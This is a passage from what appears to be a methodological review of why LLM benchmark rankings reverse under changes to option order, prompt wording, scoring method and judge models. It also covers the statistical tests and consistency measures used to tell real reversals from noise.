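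Parupudi also notes that the grid contains only four-option questions and always takes the most probable token, and that the same controlled test was not possible on leading commercial models. The study also accidentally put the correct answer first in the original order of all 679 TruthfulQA items. Leaving these items out reduced the number of winners from four to three, but option order still had the smallest effect and scoring the largest. A reader who rejects likelihood scoring for chat models can drop the two configurations that use it, which leaves two winners, gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b.

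### What likelihood scoring measures

Parupudi's likelihood prompts gave the model only the question, without the list of options, and the program checked how probable each option was as the next piece of text. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense in that form, and the model can't compare the options. The comparison therefore changes the task as well as the scoring rule.

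Other kinds of likelihood scoring, such as the one in the original MMLU code, keep the list of options in the prompt. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction between scoring options shown in the prompt and ranking separate statements by the probability the model assigns to each. Results for one kind may not apply to the other.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) points out that likelihood scoring needs no program to find the answer in a reply, gives the same score on every run and is less affected by the order of the options. In Parupudi's version, order can't matter because the model never sees the options in a list.

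*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that likelihood scoring severely lowered results on every multiple-choice benchmark it tested, compared with letting the model write an answer. Likelihood scoring gives the model no chance to work out the answer in writing. If users will read the model's replies, a test of written answers is usually more relevant to them.

The effect of the scoring method is also harder to average out than the effect of option order. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that variation between prompts shrinks as an evaluator averages over more of them, while the effect of a fixed scoring method remains no matter how many prompts the evaluator adds. Averaging six option orders gives a better estimate of one ability, but averaging likelihood scores with scores for written answers mixes two abilities, and the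 result depends on how much weight each gets.

### Do neighboring models really tie?

Parupudi also argues that the harness creates most of the order between neighboring models. An item is stable for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26. Parupudi compared each of the 11 pairs of neighbors in the reference ranking on the items that were stable for both models. Five pairs had identical results on these items, four differed on a single item, and two differed on several items but got the same number right. On average, 95.7% of the gap between two neighbors came from the other items. Parupudi recommends comparing models on the items that are stable for both.

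Counting only the items on which both models' results are stable would discard most of the useful evidence. Suppose model A gets an item right in all 26 configurations and model B gets it right in only five. This is good evidence that A is better at the item, but the method excludes it because B's result isn't stable. An item can count in A's favor only if A always gets it right and B always gets it wrong.

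Even a model that knows nothing would rarely be wrong 26 times in a row. For example, each of the four options comes first in at least one of Parupudi's six orders, so a model that always picks the first option would be right at least once and wrong at least once on every item. It would have no stable items, and the method would not distinguish it from the best model in the study.

In one of the 11 pairs, Mixtral-8x7b beat llama3.2-3b by 8.2 points in the reference configuration and didn't fall behind it in any of the other 25. Parupudi classifies their order as manufactured by the harness because the two models were level on the 230 items that were stable for both. But an order that holds in all 26 configurations is as robust as this grid can show.

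Parupudi acknowledges that the stable sets are small, at 72 to 336 items, and doesn't claim that neighboring models are equally good. The reversal counts are better evidence that the harness matters. Ten of the 11 pairs changed order at least once, and in three of them the model with the lower reference rank led in most configurations.

### Shorter benchmarks keep the unstable items

Running thousands of items is expensive, so some researchers shorten benchmarks by choosing the items with the highest *discrimination*, those that strong models tend to get right and weak models tend to get wrong. Parupudi found that these items are also slightly less stable. On an average item, 85% of the models changed between right and wrong, compared with 96% on the 100 most discriminating items. Across all items, the correlation between discrimination and instability was modest (0.28).

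Selecting the most discriminating items had a small effect on the ranking. On the full benchmark, four models came first in at least one configuration. That number rose to 5.1 on average with 100 random items, and to 5.7 with the 100 most discriminating items. Most of the increase came from having fewer items, since each item out of 100 is worth a full percentage point and can easily change the winner.

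The choice of the 100 items was also partly random. With only 12 models, discrimination takes few distinct values, and 102 items were tied at the cutoff, so random tie-breaks decided 64 of the 100 places. Parupudi repeated the selection many times and reports the average, which was higher than for random items in all eight versions of the analysis.

Keeping only stable items would not easily solve the problem. An item that every model always answers correctly is perfectly stable but doesn't help show which model is better. The items that separate two models are often ones that at least one of them answers with low confidence, and those answers also change most easily.

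### Reversals with the option order fixed

*SafetyRepro*, in which Li and colleagues introduced the reversal share, shows how much rankings can change even when option order stays fixed. It tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B on five benchmarks related to alignment, meaning whether models behave as people intend. The benchmarks were TruthfulQA; BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, which test social bias; ToxiGen, which tests the recognition of implied hate speech; and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests.

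Li and colleagues combined four prompts, three choices for the number of solved examples and three sampling settings, which makes 36 configurations in which the model writes its answer. Likelihood scoring involves no sampling, so it adds 12 more. CrowS-Pairs can be scored only by likelihood, so it has just those 12.

The table shows the highest reversal share for any pair of models. The number in brackets is how many of the six possible rankings of the three models appeared.

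| Benchmark | All configurations | Written answers | Likelihood scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 (5) | 0.361 (4) | 0.000 (1) |
| BBQ | 0.438 (4) | 0.250 (3) | 0.083 (2) |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 (5) | 0.361 (5) | 0.417 (3) |
| XSTest | 0.292 (6) | 0.361 (6) | 0.167 (3) |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 (3) | – | 0.250 (3) |

On TruthfulQA, likelihood scoring gave the same ranking in all 12 configurations, but this ranking disagreed with most of those based on written answers. In the pair with the share of 0.479, one model led in all 12 configurations with likelihood scoring but in only about a third of the configurations with written answers. An evaluator who used only likelihood scoring would have no sign that another common method usually reverses the order of these two models.

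Yi is the clearest example of scoring changing a model's rank. On subsets of the TruthfulQA questions, it ranked first with written answers and a minimal prompt, but last when likelihood scoring replaced the written answers. For Qwen, switching the scoring method changed the TruthfulQA score by up to 46.8 points.

On XSTest, an evaluator could obtain any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the configuration. But all six would almost certainly appear across 48 configurations even if the models were equally good and each configuration ranked them at random. One of the six appeared only with the most random sampling setting. Each benchmark had only 292 to 295 items, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and many of the small reversals might not recur with other questions.

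Larger models' scores still varied with the test configuration. Li and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-32B and Yi-1.5-34B in four basic configurations, two with each scoring method. On XSTest, the gap between Qwen's best and worst scores was 34.6 points for the 7B model but only 6.8 for the 32B model. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew from 49.4 points for the 7B model to 63.1 for the 32B model. Yi's scores likewise became much more stable on XSTest and ToxiGen but not on TruthfulQA or BBQ.

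The same nominal settings don't guarantee comparable scores either. Li and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B on TruthfulQA in three popular evaluation packages and got scores of 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7%. As in the MMLU case from 2023, the packages compared different things: full answers, answers joined to the question, or answer letters. Each package also drew its own 300 questions, so sampling explains some of the difference.

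### Markers and image compression

Tests with images involve further choices that seem irrelevant. Some benchmarks mark two points in a photo and ask, for example, which is closer to the camera. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 16 alternatives to the usual marker, a small red circle, varying its color, shape, size and label position.

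Some changes to the markers reversed the order of models. On a large set of depth questions, Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash when the markers were red but lost to it when they were blue. On a task that involves matching points between two photos, smaller label text lowered Llama 4 Scout's score by over 10 points and moved it from third place to sixth. Changes to size or label position generally mattered more than changes to color or shape, and no marker was best for every model.

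The most dramatic example is weaker than it looks, partly because one of its rank changes depends on single answers. It uses depth questions from BLINK, a widely used benchmark, and the published percentages correspond to 85 questions. With larger label text, the small model InternVL3-8B rose from fourth place to third, passing Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its correct answers only went from 65 to 66 while Gemini's went from 66 to 65. Feng and colleagues also chose the marker and the set of questions together to show how someone could manipulate a leaderboard. The effect of square markers is more substantial, since InternVL3-8B fell to 54 correct answers and eighth place.

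Marker design affects scores beyond this example. Feng and colleagues compared markers on the same photos and found that, for every model, at least one alternative marker changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount. This doesn't show that each reversal would recur, and depth scores typically changed less on the larger set of questions.

JPEG compression that people can hardly see also reordered the models on BLINK's depth questions. On MME, a more general test of image understanding, the same four compression settings caused only one pair of models to change places. The depth questions depend on fine visual detail, so small changes to the pixels probably matter more there.

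Image order can have a larger effect than any of these choices. Changing the marker altered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by up to 13 points. In Zhang's experiment, moving the image from the start of the prompt to the end lowered the same model's score on pet breeds by 33 points. The comparison is rough because the tasks and scoring methods differ, but it shows that not every change in input order has as small an effect as shuffling answer options.

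### Opinion questions and commercial models

Option order may also matter more when no answer is correct. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinions and measured which views the models agreed with. Changing the labels or order of the options had a larger effect than rephrasing the question. In most cases, reversing the options reversed the apparent effect of the training mixture. This fits the evidence that answers flip most often when a model assigns two options almost equal probability.

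*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on wording for commercial models. It tested small prompt changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks, but compared rankings only for six open models. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, though one swap between two models was enough to count. Adding quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt changed the rankings most, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no solved examples.

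Romanou and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the latter with minimal reasoning. The most harmful change to individual words, such as adding typos, lowered Claude's score by 6.5 points on average and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most harmful paraphrase lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7, a difference large enough to reverse a close ranking. Reasoning before answering only slightly reduced Claude's average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

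The most harmful word changes lowered scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points. Option order had a smaller effect on the newer models that Song and colleagues tested, none of which varied by more than 2.6 points across eight orders. Wording may therefore matter more than order for leading models too, but the two experiments used different models and questions, and adding typos is a harsher test than switching between two reasonable prompts.

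Likelihood scoring is less relevant to these models. It requires the probability of each option's text, which companies generally don't provide, so Hua and colleagues could use it only on their four open models. A leaderboard of commercial models usually scores written replies, so the main scoring question is whether a program or another model reads those replies correctly. None of these studies varied option order, wording and scoring together on leading commercial models, so the ranking of these three factors is well supported only for open models that answer without reasoning.

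## Are the reversals real, or noise and scoring faults?

The widest reversals are real in the sense that they would almost certainly appear again in a second run or with a new set of similar questions. Many narrower ones could be due to chance, and at least one wide one may have occurred because the scoring program misread the models' replies. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to check how much the ranking depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include and on random variation in the models' replies, and whether the program reads those replies correctly.

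### Chance in the items

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked, and a different selection would produce different scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. This difference isn't reliable evidence that the second model is better, because a score near 50 typically varies by about five questions from one set of 100 to the next.

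If both models answer the same items, the evaluator can use a sharper test. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to show which is better, so only the items that exactly one model gets right count. Let *b* be the number that only A gets right and *c* the number that only B gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these items is like a fair coin toss, and the test asks how often *b* + *c* tosses would split at least as unevenly as *b* to *c*. This is McNemar's test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, uses the exact coin-toss version. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximation,

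χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

which has to exceed 3.84 to pass at the usual 5% level.

Suppose model A leads model B by four points on 100 items. If A alone is right on 12 items and B alone on eight, 20 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about half the time. If A alone is right on four items and B alone on none, the probability of such an uneven split falls to 12.5%, which is still too high to rule out luck. With six items to none, it would be about 3%, which is low enough.

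For larger tests, the standard error of the gap is often easier to work with. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the item-by-item differences, because models tend to miss the same questions and the shared difficulty cancels out. Wang did this for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the accuracy and *N* the number of items. At 80% accuracy on 1,000 items this is 1.3 points, so a gap has to be about 2.5 points to be statistically significant. Treating the two scores as unrelated would raise that threshold to 3.5 points.

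These tests assume the questions are independent. If several questions share a passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated grouped questions and found that ignoring the groups made the standard error of a model's score too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1.

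### Testing the change in the gap

A reversal involves two gaps, and testing each separately can mislead. Suppose A leads by 3 points under one configuration and trails by half a point under another, and each gap has a standard error of 1.3 points. Only the first gap is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that A's advantage depends on the configuration. The relevant test is of the change in the gap, which is 3.5 points. If the two gaps vary independently, the standard error of that change is about 1.8 points, so the change falls just short of significance at the 5% level.

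Testing each gap separately can also miss a real change. In Hanna and Feng's comparison of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini, neither gap reached two standard errors on the cautious assumption that the models' mistakes were unrelated, but the change in the gap did.

A better method is to test the change in the gap directly, item by item. An evaluator scores each item +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise, under both configurations, then subtracts each item's second score from its first. The average of these differences is the change in the gap, and their spread gives its standard error. The evaluator can also use the sign-flip test in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models. The test randomly reverses the signs of the item differences many times and counts how often the average is as large as the real one. *evalci* applies it to the gap between two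 models, but it works equally well for a change in the gap.

The results show a reversal only if model A is clearly ahead of model B under one configuration and clearly behind under the other. A change in the gap isn't enough, because A's lead may only have shrunk, say from ten points to four. If the two gaps are statistically significant in opposite directions, the change between them is significant too.

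### Luck between closely matched models

Closely matched models will often change places even if neither configuration favors either model. For example, two models might each get 70 of 100 items right and 20 wrong under any prompt, while each new prompt is like a new coin toss on the other ten. In a second pair, model A might reliably get 74 right instead of 70, making it better by four items on average. The table shows how likely each pair is to change places at least once.

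| Configurations tested | Equally good models | A better by four items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 4% |
| 6 | 92% | 12% |
| 26 | over 99% | 42% |

In the second pair, B comes out ahead in only about 2% of configurations, but an evaluator who tries 26 of them has a 42% chance of finding one. The true figures would be somewhat lower because real configurations overlap, and several may share the same wording. Even so, finding one reversal in a large grid is weak evidence that the configuration matters. The reversal share is more informative because it is near zero for a pair like this one.

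Fixing the sampling settings so that the model always gives the same reply does not remove this kind of luck either. It only means that the evaluator gets the same lucky or unlucky answers on every run.

First place is especially unstable when several candidates are close. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 prompts for each of three small models, using five random samples of the same benchmark. With 200 MMLU questions per sample, Mistral-7B had a different best prompt in each of the five samples. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rankings agreed well overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, but four different prompts ranked first across the five samples. The study ranked prompts rather than models, but the same arithmetic applies to a leaderboard with many close entries.

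### Testing many pairs at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20, so an evaluator who compares many pairs should expect some. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, four equally good models answered 400 questions, and testing all six pairs produced at least one false alarm 19% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, lowered that rate to 4% by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

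Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. The best scored 29.1% and the worst 23.8%. Five of the 15 pairs passed the ordinary paired test, but only three passed after the correction. One of those three failed under a different, equally reasonable statistical model, with a probability of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033.

Some benchmarks separate models much more clearly. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared nine models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on about 160 tasks. After correction, 34 of the 36 pairwise gaps remained significant, and the other two were between models adjacent in the ranking. This analysis accounts for chance variation across tasks under one setup, so it doesn't show that the ranking would hold under another.

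One way to avoid counting luck as a reversal is to first identify which pairs of models differ significantly. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far models defer to a user's beliefs, does this for 18 models. On conversational prompts, 138 of the 153 pairs differed significantly. The paper treats the other 15 pairs as ties and ignores any change in order within them.

Afolabi and Lee (2026) tested in *RankShift* whether a whole ranking changes more than ordinary variation would explain. They scored 16 models that convert page images to text, using three methods to match the output to the correct text and two file formats for the correct text. Changing only the matching method reversed between 9% and about 20% of the 120 model pairs, which they treated as ordinary variation. Six of the nine comparisons across file formats exceeded that baseline after correction, and the largest reversed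 36% of pairs. For example, GLM-OCR ranked 2nd under one combination of method and format and 13th under another, while RolmOCR rose from 14th to 5th.

The test probably overstates the certainty of these results because it treats the 120 pairs as independent, though they all come from the same 16 models. A single model that drops ten places reverses at least ten pairs. The baseline comes from changing the matching method, so it doesn't reflect chance alone, and a comparison that doesn't exceed it may still contain real reversals.

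### Chance in the output

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most probable token instead of sampling at random. Probable causes include tiny rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time.

Evaluators can reduce this kind of chance by running each item several times and averaging the results, but this doesn't reduce the chance that comes from the choice of items. Wang estimates the effect of averaging on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A gap between two typical models has to be about 11 points to pass a significance test if the evaluator treats their scores as unrelated, about 8 if the evaluator compares them item by item, and only 2 to 4 if the evaluator also averages each model's results over many runs.

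The *same-input control* measures how much of an apparent order effect comes from randomness in the model's output. The evaluator sends the same prompt several times for each item, calculates the share of items whose answer changes (the flip rate), and subtracts it from the flip rate with different orders. Both measurements must use the same number of runs, because more runs give an answer more chances to change.

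Paruchuri and colleagues ran this control with six identical prompts per item, to match the six orders in their main experiment. The table shows the results for medical questions with several images (MedFrameQA) and with supporting passages (MedXpertQA). The last column shows how far flips with changed orders exceed flips with identical prompts, as a share of the flips with changed orders.

| Test | Model | Identical prompts | Changed orders | Excess |
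|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFrameQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 10% | about 70% |
| MedFrameQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 14% | about 29% |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 20% | about 45% |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 21% | about 29% |

When answer options were reordered on MMLU-Pro, 51% to 75% of the flips were in excess of those that occurred with identical prompts. Order therefore matters for both models, but much of the apparent order sensitivity is ordinary randomness. For Gemini Flash, the flip rate with identical prompts was more than two-thirds of the rate with changed orders on both medical tests. The smallest excess, four percentage points on MedFrameQA, is about eight of 195 items.

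The control covers only these two Gemini models at temperature zero, and Paruchuri and colleagues report eight of the 12 planned combinations of model and dataset. At temperatures of 0.7 and above, the share due to order became too unstable to estimate. The Claude and ChatGPT models in the study didn't accept a temperature setting, so their answers may vary more between identical prompts. That could explain some of the difference between ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on reordered documents.

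A flip rate also doesn't show whether the ranking changes. The evaluator has to repeat the whole benchmark under the same configuration to see how often two models change places.

### Judge models that change their verdicts

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested judge models, which read other models' answers and decide which is better. Four judges assessed ten models ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs on two benchmarks, and about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on one of these benchmarks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

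With Gemini as the judge, these changes mostly cancelled out. For every top-group size Ayyagari checked, the group contained the same models in all ten runs, and only neighbors in the middle of the ranking changed places. The two Sonnet judges were less reliable, and their top three or top five contained different models in about half of the pairs of runs.

Replacing the judge had a larger effect than rerunning it. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, Gemini and the Sonnet judges disagreed about which model was better in 18% to 29% of model pairs, although a length limit that cut off some answers may have affected this. Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs in which one model should be better, mainly because of its place in its developer's range or on public leaderboards. Gemini ranked 12 of these pairs in the expected order in all ten runs, but only eight were ranked that way in every run of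 every judge that assessed them.

Even a perfectly consistent judge would leave much of the ranking uncertain. With Gemini as the judge, four to six of the nine pairs of neighbors in the ten-model ranking were too close to tell apart. Ayyagari attributes this mainly to the limited number of prompts.

### Unreadable answers

A scoring program that can't find an answer in a reply usually marks the item wrong. If a new configuration makes one model's replies harder for the program to read, the model falls in the ranking without getting worse at the task.

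Scoring faults are a serious problem for one of the widest reversals, between gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b when Parupudi changed the option labels from letters to digits. The program allowed only eight tokens per reply, and Parupudi did not separate unreadable replies from wrong answers, leaving that to future work. No model scored above 63% with digit labels, although seven had scored about 80% or more with letters. Changing the labels doesn't remove that much knowledge from a model, so a large part of the fall probably comes from replies that hit the token limit before giving a digit.

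The program can also misread a reply. It converts the text to capitals and looks for a standalone letter from A to D, so a reply that begins "This is a question about" counts as the answer A. Parupudi published the results for every item, including the number of configurations in which the program found no answer, so other researchers could measure part of this effect without rerunning the models.

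When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the scoring program could read only about 88% of the replies on ToxiGen and 91% on XSTest. To check whether this caused the reversals, Li and colleagues repeated the analysis using only configurations in which at least 95% of each model's replies were readable. The highest reversal share stayed the same on TruthfulQA and BBQ and changed by 0.01 or less on ToxiGen and XSTest. All six possible rankings of the three models still appeared on XSTest.

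Unreadable replies therefore don't explain most of these reversals, though the remaining 5% could move a score by up to five points. Chance in which questions the benchmark includes is a bigger concern. Li and colleagues took three random subsets of TruthfulQA, each with 80% of the questions, and got the same rankings in the four configurations they tried, apart from one tie. But subsets that large share most of their questions, so they are much more alike than new sets of questions would be. Li and colleagues also didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made.

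### Is sensitivity to prompts mostly a scoring fault?

Hua and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompts per benchmark. In the most striking case, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and a judge model marked them, the standard deviation was half a point.

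Rankings also became more stable. With the same four open models, the average rank correlation between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions. It rose from 0.59 to 0.87 on NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about stories in their own words. The original NarrativeQA scoring counted words shared with the reference answer, so it penalized correct answers that were worded differently. Careful rules can evidently work as well as a judge model. On MATH, the usual scoring program already recognized equivalent formulas, and the correlation was 0.96 with or without a judge.

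The argument is convincing for benchmarks like NarrativeQA but less so for multiple-choice ones. Likelihood scoring involves no written reply that could be misread, and replacing it with written answers also changes the task. The prompts varied the wording and labels but not the order of the options, so the experiment doesn't test whether order effects are scoring faults.

Hua and colleagues had people mark 600 answers per benchmark, covering 50 questions under each of 12 prompts. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions were either right under every prompt or wrong under every prompt. On GPQA, the graduate science test, only 52% were, and the model got the rest right under some prompts and wrong under others. Since people marked the answers, a good part of the sensitivity on hard questions comes from the model rather than from scoring faults, though some of it may be chance variation in the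 output or near-guessing.

A judge model may also be sensitive to the wording of its own prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) replies to Hua and colleagues that even if a judge absorbs the effect of the benchmark's prompt, researchers still have to measure how much the judge depends on its own. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured this by rewording the judge's instructions. The ranking of models on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, did not change. On SQuAD v2, where the judge only has to decide whether an answer is correct, Kendall's tau between rankings averaged 0.18, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third.

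Hua and colleagues switched the judge on ARC-Challenge from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-4o-mini, and the scores and rank correlations barely changed. So a judge model seems safe for checking a multiple-choice letter against an answer key, but less safe for grading open answers.

### Rankings that hold

In several experiments, rankings stayed mostly the same when the configuration changed, usually because the models' scores were far apart. On the German benchmark *MÖVE*, changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by 0.034, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Individual models still moved by up to seven places.

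*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested seven models on questions about images, using 48 prompt formats and a procedure that controls for the order of the options. On two of the five benchmarks, the top model stayed first while the models below it changed rank. On two others, no model kept a stable rank. The prompt format therefore affected the rankings even after controlling for option order.

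In Afolabi and Lee's experiment, replacing the digital originals of the pages with scanned copies reversed the ranking within only 10% of model pairs, but the top model fell from first to sixth.

Correcting for a known bias can also remove some of the rank reversals. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* compared two ways of correcting for option order: adjusting for a model's general preference for certain options, and combining the model's results for a list of options and the same list reversed. Both narrowed the range of a model's scores by similar amounts, but combining the two lists left fewer rank reversals, so a narrower range doesn't guarantee a more stable ranking. Combining the lists also made more answers consistently wrong as well as more consistently right, so stability doesn't guarantee accuracy.

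### Which reversals survive the checks?

The table applies these checks to the clearest reversals in the earlier experiments. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means the first model leads. The standard errors are estimated using Wang's rule for gaps of up to 20 points, and by treating the models' mistakes as unrelated for larger gaps.

| Change | Models | Items | Gaps | In standard errors |
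|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct answers at A, then at D | llama-30B, falcon-inst-40B | 14,042 | +29.9, −27.9 | over 40, over 40 |
| Reasoning first, then answer first (hidden numbers) | Qwen2.5-7B, LLaDA-8B | 1,000 | +22.8, −27.9 | over 10, over 10 |
| Image first, then last (pet breeds) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B | 2,600 | +4.4, −25.0 | 7, over 20 |
| Left/right problems, original, then rewritten | Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5 | 1,800 | +5.8, −6.7 | 7, 8 |
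| Letter labels, then digits | gemma4-31b, qwen3-14b | 3,679 | +8.0, −2.5 or more | 13, at least 3 |
| Letter only, then reasoning (MMLU) | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini | 1,140 | +2.6, −2.4 | 2.4, 2.5 |
| Answer first, then reasoning first (BigBench) | GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70b | 447 | +2.7, −4.2 | 1.5, 2.4 |

The first four reversals are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of items, even after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Scoring faults are also unlikely to explain the image result, because Zhang compared the probabilities of the option labels, so there were no written replies to misread. But we can't infer much about ordinary benchmarks from some of these reversals. No normal test puts every correct answer at A, the hidden-number problems are artificial, and the left/right result probably comes from the wording rather than the order of the premises.

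The reversal seen when letters are changed to digits is unlikely to be chance, but it does not pass the check for unreadable answers. Many of the reversals between likelihood scoring and written answers in the two grids are also too consistent to be luck, but they compare two different tasks. Qwen-VL and LLaVA's reversal on contradictions is too large for chance, though it may partly reflect which label each model tends to choose.

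The reversal between Claude Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini is borderline. By Wang's rule, both gaps are significant at the usual 0.05 cutoff, with p-values of about 0.02, and the reversal remains when unreadable replies are removed. But four models and two benchmarks give 12 pairs to compare, which lowers the cutoff to about 0.004, and neither gap meets it. Claude also led when Hanna and Feng combined four option orders, which is another reason to doubt the reversal.

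The BigBench reversal could be noise because GPT-4o-mini's initial lead was too small. The reversals from rewording theorems and adding image markers could also be noise, since the first involved only a handful of errors and the second moved a small model up one place by a single answer.

Some of the reversals from randomly shuffling all of MMLU may well be repeatable, because with 14,042 items even a one-point gap is more than two standard errors. The reversals are also small, since no pair that changed places had been more than 1.4 points apart.

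## How should consistency be scored beside accuracy?

A benchmark that tests several arrangements should separately report mean accuracy, all-conditions accuracy, and how often answers change. Consistency alone isn't enough to rank models, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Combining accuracy and consistency into one score hides the choice of how much weight each gets, and one published formula can give a model a higher score for getting fewer questions right.

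### Seven measures

Suppose an evaluator gives a model *N* items, each in *K* arrangements. All seven measures below use the same *N* × *K* answers. They compare answers by content, so a model that picks "heat" when it is option A and again when it is option B hasn't changed its answer.

| Measure | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | right answers / (*N* × *K*) | being right, in any arrangement |
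| Worst-condition accuracy | lowest of the *K* accuracies | a good score in the least favorable arrangement |
| All-conditions accuracy | items right in all *K* arrangements / *N* | being right every time |
| Majority-vote accuracy | items whose most common answer is right / *N* | being right more often than giving any one wrong answer |
| Flip rate (lower is better) | items with two or more different answers / *N* | never changing an answer, right or wrong |
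| Pairwise agreement | matching pairs of answers / (*K*(*K* − 1)/2), averaged over items | rarely changing an answer, right or wrong |
| Recall spread (lower is better) | standard deviation of accuracy across the positions of the correct answer | being equally accurate wherever the correct answer is |

The "consistency" in the SCORE results is pairwise agreement. Recall spread comes from the 2023 experiments on option letters by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues.

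All-conditions accuracy cannot exceed worst-condition accuracy, which cannot exceed the mean. The first limit holds because an item answered correctly in every arrangement is also answered correctly in the worst one.

### One comparison, two winners

In this example, two models answer 100 items, each shown in four arrangements. Model A is always right on 60 items and right in two of the four arrangements on the other 40. Model B is always right on 76 items and gives the same wrong answer every time on the other 24. To calculate the recall spread, we assume the arrangements are the four rotations of the option list, so each correct answer appears once in every position.

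| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 80% | 76% | A |
| Worst-condition accuracy | 60–80% | 76% | depends |
| All-conditions accuracy | 60% | 76% | B |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 60–100% | 76% | depends |
| Flip rate | 40% | 0% | B |
| Pairwise agreement | 67–73% | 100% | B |
| Recall spread | 0–20 points | 0 points | B, or a tie |

Some of A's results are ranges because they depend on which two arrangements A gets right for each unstable item and which wrong answers it gives, and the description includes neither. If A gets all 40 unstable items right in the same two arrangements, it scores 100% in those and 60% in the others. If its correct answers are spread evenly across the arrangements, it scores 80% in all four. An evaluator who runs a single arrangement could therefore find A anywhere from 16 points behind B to 24 points ahead.

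A's score under majority voting depends on whether its two wrong answers to a question match. If they differ, the correct answer wins with two votes to one each for the wrong answers, and A could score 100%. If they match, the vote is tied at two each, which the table's lower figure counts as wrong.

Worst-condition accuracy and recall spread detect different problems. Suppose A gets the 40 unstable items right only when the correct answer is in one of the first two positions, and the benchmark spreads its correct answers evenly. A then scores 80% in every rotation, so its worst-condition accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, but its recall spread is 20 points. If A instead gets those items right only in the first two rotations, perhaps because its training data included similar lists, its worst-condition accuracy falls to 60% and its recall spread is zero.

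Someone who asks each question once, in an arbitrary order, gets more correct answers from A. But if they need an answer that doesn't depend on the order, they can rely on B for 76 items and on A for only 60.

### Requiring every rotation to be right

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses all-conditions accuracy as the main score for its 3,217 questions about images. Its method, CircularEval, rotates the options until each has appeared in every position, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. The program can stop at the first mistake, so a four-option question needs at most four runs and often fewer.

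CircularEval is meant to limit the credit for guessing. It repeats each question with the options rotated and counts it as correct only if the model is right every time. A model that guesses afresh each time has a 25% chance of getting a four-option question right once, but only a 0.4% chance of getting it right all four times. A model that always picks A gets no credit. OpenFlamingo v2, an early open model, scored 36.7% with one arrangement and 2.6% under CircularEval.

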